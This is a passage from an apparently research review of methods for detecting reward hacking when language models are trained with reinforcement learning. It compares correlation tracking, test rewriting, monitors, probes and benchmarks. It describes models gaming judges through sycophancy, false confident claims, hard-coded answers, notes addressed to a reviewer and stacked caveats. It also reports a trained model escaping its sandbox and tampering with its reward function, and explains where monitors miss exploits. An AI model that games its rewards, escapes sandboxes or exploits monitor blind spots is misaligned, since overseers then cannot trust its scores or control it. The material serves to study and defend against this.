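By the definitions above, this is method transfer, because the idea and formula carried over but the threshold and the source of gold scores did not. For agents, the tracker raises an alarm when the correlation falls by 0.5 over a window of 50 time steps. For language models, the threshold was set from early checkpoints and corresponded to falls of 0.12 and 0.15, and human ratings replaced the true reward as the gold scores. The agent experiments used Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds, so neither they nor the language-model experiments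 tested a language model writing code to pass tests.

The tracker also has a blind spot. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and an exploit that adds $b$ to the score occurs in a share $p$ of answers, regardless of their quality. Without other noise, the correlation between proxy and true scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + b^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and the bonus of 0.5 from the medical example, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.97 when 1 percent of answers contain the exploit, to 0.80 at 10 percent, and to 0.62 at 50 percent. It then rises back to 1 as the exploit spreads to all answers, because a bonus that every answer gets doesn't change their order, so a developer who checks only then would see perfect agreement.

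The tracker is even less sensitive to gradual drift. In the earlier example of twenty mild features, the correlation falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. The gap between the average scores would reveal this drift, so a developer who already collects gold scores should compute both the correlation and the gap.

Collecting those gold scores is also the main expense. The fall in correlation that triggered the alarm for GPT-4, from 0.84 to 0.69, is about 2.5 standard errors with 100 human-rated answers per checkpoint and about 1.7 with 50. Akter and colleagues say that their system needs no human labels after its initial calibration, but they don't explain how it could then keep tracking agreement with humans.

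The strongest reason to combine correlation tracking with rewriting tests is that they miss different exploits. The table gives the share of each kind of exploit that each method caught. Akter and colleagues constructed the last three kinds for this comparison.

| Exploit | Rewriting tests | Correlation tracking | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% | 72% |
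| Sycophancy | 12% | 67% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

Reformatting can't expose a false statement, because it is just as false in a list as in a paragraph. This suggests that tests based on rewriting would have done poorly on the biographies and sycophantic answers from Wong and colleagues.

### How early the warning came

Akter and colleagues report a median warning time of three checkpoints in runs of ten, with the middle half of cases between two and four. They measure from the alarm to the point where human raters prefer the model's answers less than half the time, which comes later than the onset step used in other experiments. An alarm raised after exploitation is well established can therefore still count as a long warning.

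The reported timing also conflicts with the paper's protocol, which uses the first five checkpoints to calibrate the detector and allows no alarms during them. The reported summarization alarms came at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 as the judge and checkpoint 3 with Llama. If quality declined three checkpoints after each alarm, a detector that waited until checkpoint 6 would have given one checkpoint of warning with GPT-4 and none with Llama.

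The figures for agents don't show whether stress-testing works in that setting. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall on the same number of episodes. Its framework had six detectors, and none of them changed the environment to see whether the reward persisted.

In a review of 50 missed cases from the agent experiments, 22 percent were gradual changes that the detectors' short windows had failed to pick up. About two thirds of the exploitation in these experiments emerged gradually, so this weakness affects the more common kind. Overall, the work gives moderate support for tracking agreement with gold scores in many settings, and weak support for a particular warning time.

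### One prompt for many kinds of exploit

Testing whether a detector transfers requires a different experiment, one that keeps the detector fixed and changes the data. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows. Six low-cost language models, all given the same prompt, estimated the probability that each of 5,021 responses from six of the datasets was reward hacking.

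The AUC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. False alarm rates varied more. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of honest responses and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3 percent, or about 6 and 90 per batch of 256. A threshold that suits one model can be useless for another, even with the same prompt.

Two of the benchmark's categories roughly correspond to judge-graded and test-graded work. Style gaming covers responses that exploit surface features of a scoring rule, such as a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives, while evaluation gaming covers those that pass an automatic check without solving the problem, such as hard-coded answers. The four stronger models with complete results were 91 to 95 percent accurate on style gaming and 79 to 92 percent on evaluation gaming. This suggests that general-purpose models detect exploits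 of judges at least as well as exploits of tests.

That is probably too optimistic for real judge-graded training. Much of the style gaming comes from School of Reward Hacks, where the prompt states the flawed scoring rule. A reader who knows the grader counts positive words can easily see why the superlatives are there. In CHERRL, where nothing documented the judge's biases, the chain-of-thought monitors missed all three medical runs.

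Long transcripts were a bigger obstacle than the type of exploit. Two of the datasets, TRACE and METR's MALT, contain transcripts of agents using tools over many turns. On these, the same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. For three of the four, the drop in accuracy was more than twice the difference between style gaming and evaluation gaming. The two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks, exploits and labeling, so length and tool use may not be the whole cause. Still, a monitor that works on single programs may not work on a coding agent.

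### Fine-tuned detectors on unfamiliar data

Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer yes or no. They trained it on five of the six datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. AUC improved on five datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks. That dataset was the largest, so leaving it out also removed the most training data, and unfamiliar exploits may not be the only cause of the drop. The average log loss more than doubled because the fine-tuned model was much more confident in some of its mistakes. It ranked responses better on average, but a threshold chosen on familiar data might not suit new data.

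A second experiment compared two answer formats, which the benchmark calls tracks.

| Fine-tuning data | AUC on open-ended responses | AUC on multiple-choice responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Open-ended | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Detection was near-perfect on one track but at chance or worse on the other. The tracks don't correspond to coding and judge-graded training, and they contain different behaviors, since sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice data. The experiment still shows that an excellent score on familiar data is not evidence that a detector will transfer.

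Detectors transfer better between more similar settings. When Akter and colleagues fitted their detector on one language task and tested it on another, its F1 score, about 0.73 on familiar tasks, fell by no more than about two points. Switching judges lowered it by a similar amount. F1 fell further in transfers between Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds, from around 0.8 to between 0.64 and 0.72. Even within coding, the *HACKTRACE* probe that did best on familiar data did much worse in a second environment. No experiment here ran a detector fitted only to coding exploits unchanged on a judge-graded run, or the reverse.

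### A rollback in production

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large production run in which both kinds of exploitation appeared. In February 2026, the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared on tasks where no prompt had. The model was also piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint that predated the behavior and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning it.

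The two habits call for different signals. Once somebody has noticed the notes, a text search for them works unchanged in every environment. Tasks that never mention a reviewer provide a baseline, because honest responses there should contain almost no such notes, and a handful in a thousand rollouts would be enough to justify investigating. Caveats have no such baseline because honest answers contain some, so a developer has to decide how many are too many. Anthropic doesn't say which signal revealed the habits, how common they were, or when they began, so we can't use this case to estimate how much warning any detector would have given.

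Before the rollback, Anthropic had expanded its monitoring from a few classifiers to an automated review of all environments before and during training. By spring 2026, it was adding environments faster than this system could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its training mix and restored them only after repairs. The 10 percent figure doesn't measure how many environments models had exploited, because the problems included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking.

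Human reviewers dismissed some correct alarms as false, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic gives no number for this, but frequent false alarms make such mistakes easy to understand. If 10 percent of environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound ones, more than half of its flags are false, and reviewers get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismiss one correct flag in five, the process catches only 64 percent of the flawed environments. Published detector scores leave out this review step, which applies equally to coding and judge-graded training.

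### Does an alarm in one task predict hacking in another?

The notes to the reviewer make predictive transfer plausible. A habit rewarded in some environments also appeared in others that had never rewarded it, so detecting it in the first group could in principle have given early warning of it in the second. But Anthropic doesn't report the order in which the notes appeared, or whether the environments were coding tasks, judged tasks or both.

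A later experiment shows that the spread can go much further. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function to get high scores. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that extensive reward hacking can change behavior far from the original tasks. It is much weaker evidence about early alarms, because Anthropic tested the model after it had trained on many exploits, whereas a developer's first alarm may concern one exploit in 1 percent of rollouts.

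How far reward exploitation spreads from one task to another also depends on the model, as EleutherAI found when comparing GPT-OSS with Qwen 3. If it hardly spreads between coding problems, detecting it on one of them is weak evidence about the model's medical answers.

A direct test would train copies of a model on a mixture of coding and judged tasks, with a loophole in the coding tests in only half the runs. If the model exploits the judge sooner when the coding loophole is open, the two exploits are linked, and experimenters could then measure how often a coding alarm comes first. Each half would need many runs because the onset of exploitation varies so much from run to run. Until someone does this experiment, a coding alarm is a good reason to inspect the judged tasks, but they still need inspection when there is no alarm.

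### Signal by signal

The table sorts the signals by the type of exploitation they are meant to catch. "Discrete" means one identifiable exploit, whether it spreads quickly or slowly, and "drift" means many small changes without a single cause. "Tested" means someone measured the signal, or observed how it behaved, on language models in that setting, even if they did so after the run had finished. "Inferred" means the entry is based on a calculation or on results from a similar setting. Only the gold evaluation has been tested in all four columns, and most of the signals have never been tested on drift in coding.

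| Signal | Discrete, coding | Drift, coding | Discrete, judge-graded | Drift, judge-graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate or reward curve | Inferred: alarm at about 5% of rollouts | Inferred: no step to find | Inferred: visible if the exploit pays well | Tested: reward keeps rising while quality stalls |
| Comparing groups of rollouts | Tested: 6 to 23 times less reading than random order | Untested | Tested: found an onset in all six hacked runs, from finished logs | Inferred: finds growing features but not whether they do harm |
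| Chain-of-thought monitor | Tested: better on exploits that need planning | Untested | Tested: missed three of six hacked runs | Inferred: weak, because pleasing a judge needs no plan |
| Activation probe | Tested: AUC 0.98 refitted, 0.84 with general data | Untested | Tested: AUC 0.91–0.92 refitted, 0.65–0.68 with general data | Untested |
| Judge reading single responses | Tested: AUC 0.82–0.91 | Untested | Tested: AUC 0.66–0.69 | Inferred: weak, because no single response stands out |
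| Rewriting tests | Untested | Untested | Tested: caught 76% of format exploits, 12–18% of others | Inferred: can measure one mild bias at a time |
| Gold evaluation and proxy–gold gap | Tested: exact when hidden tests are sound | Tested: gold pass rate fell while proxy rose | Tested: fails if the exploit also fools the gold judge | Tested: scores diverged over hundreds of steps |
| KL divergence | Inferred: hardly moves while the exploit is rare | Untested | Tested: surged in one collapse | Tested: useful once gold scores have located the peak |
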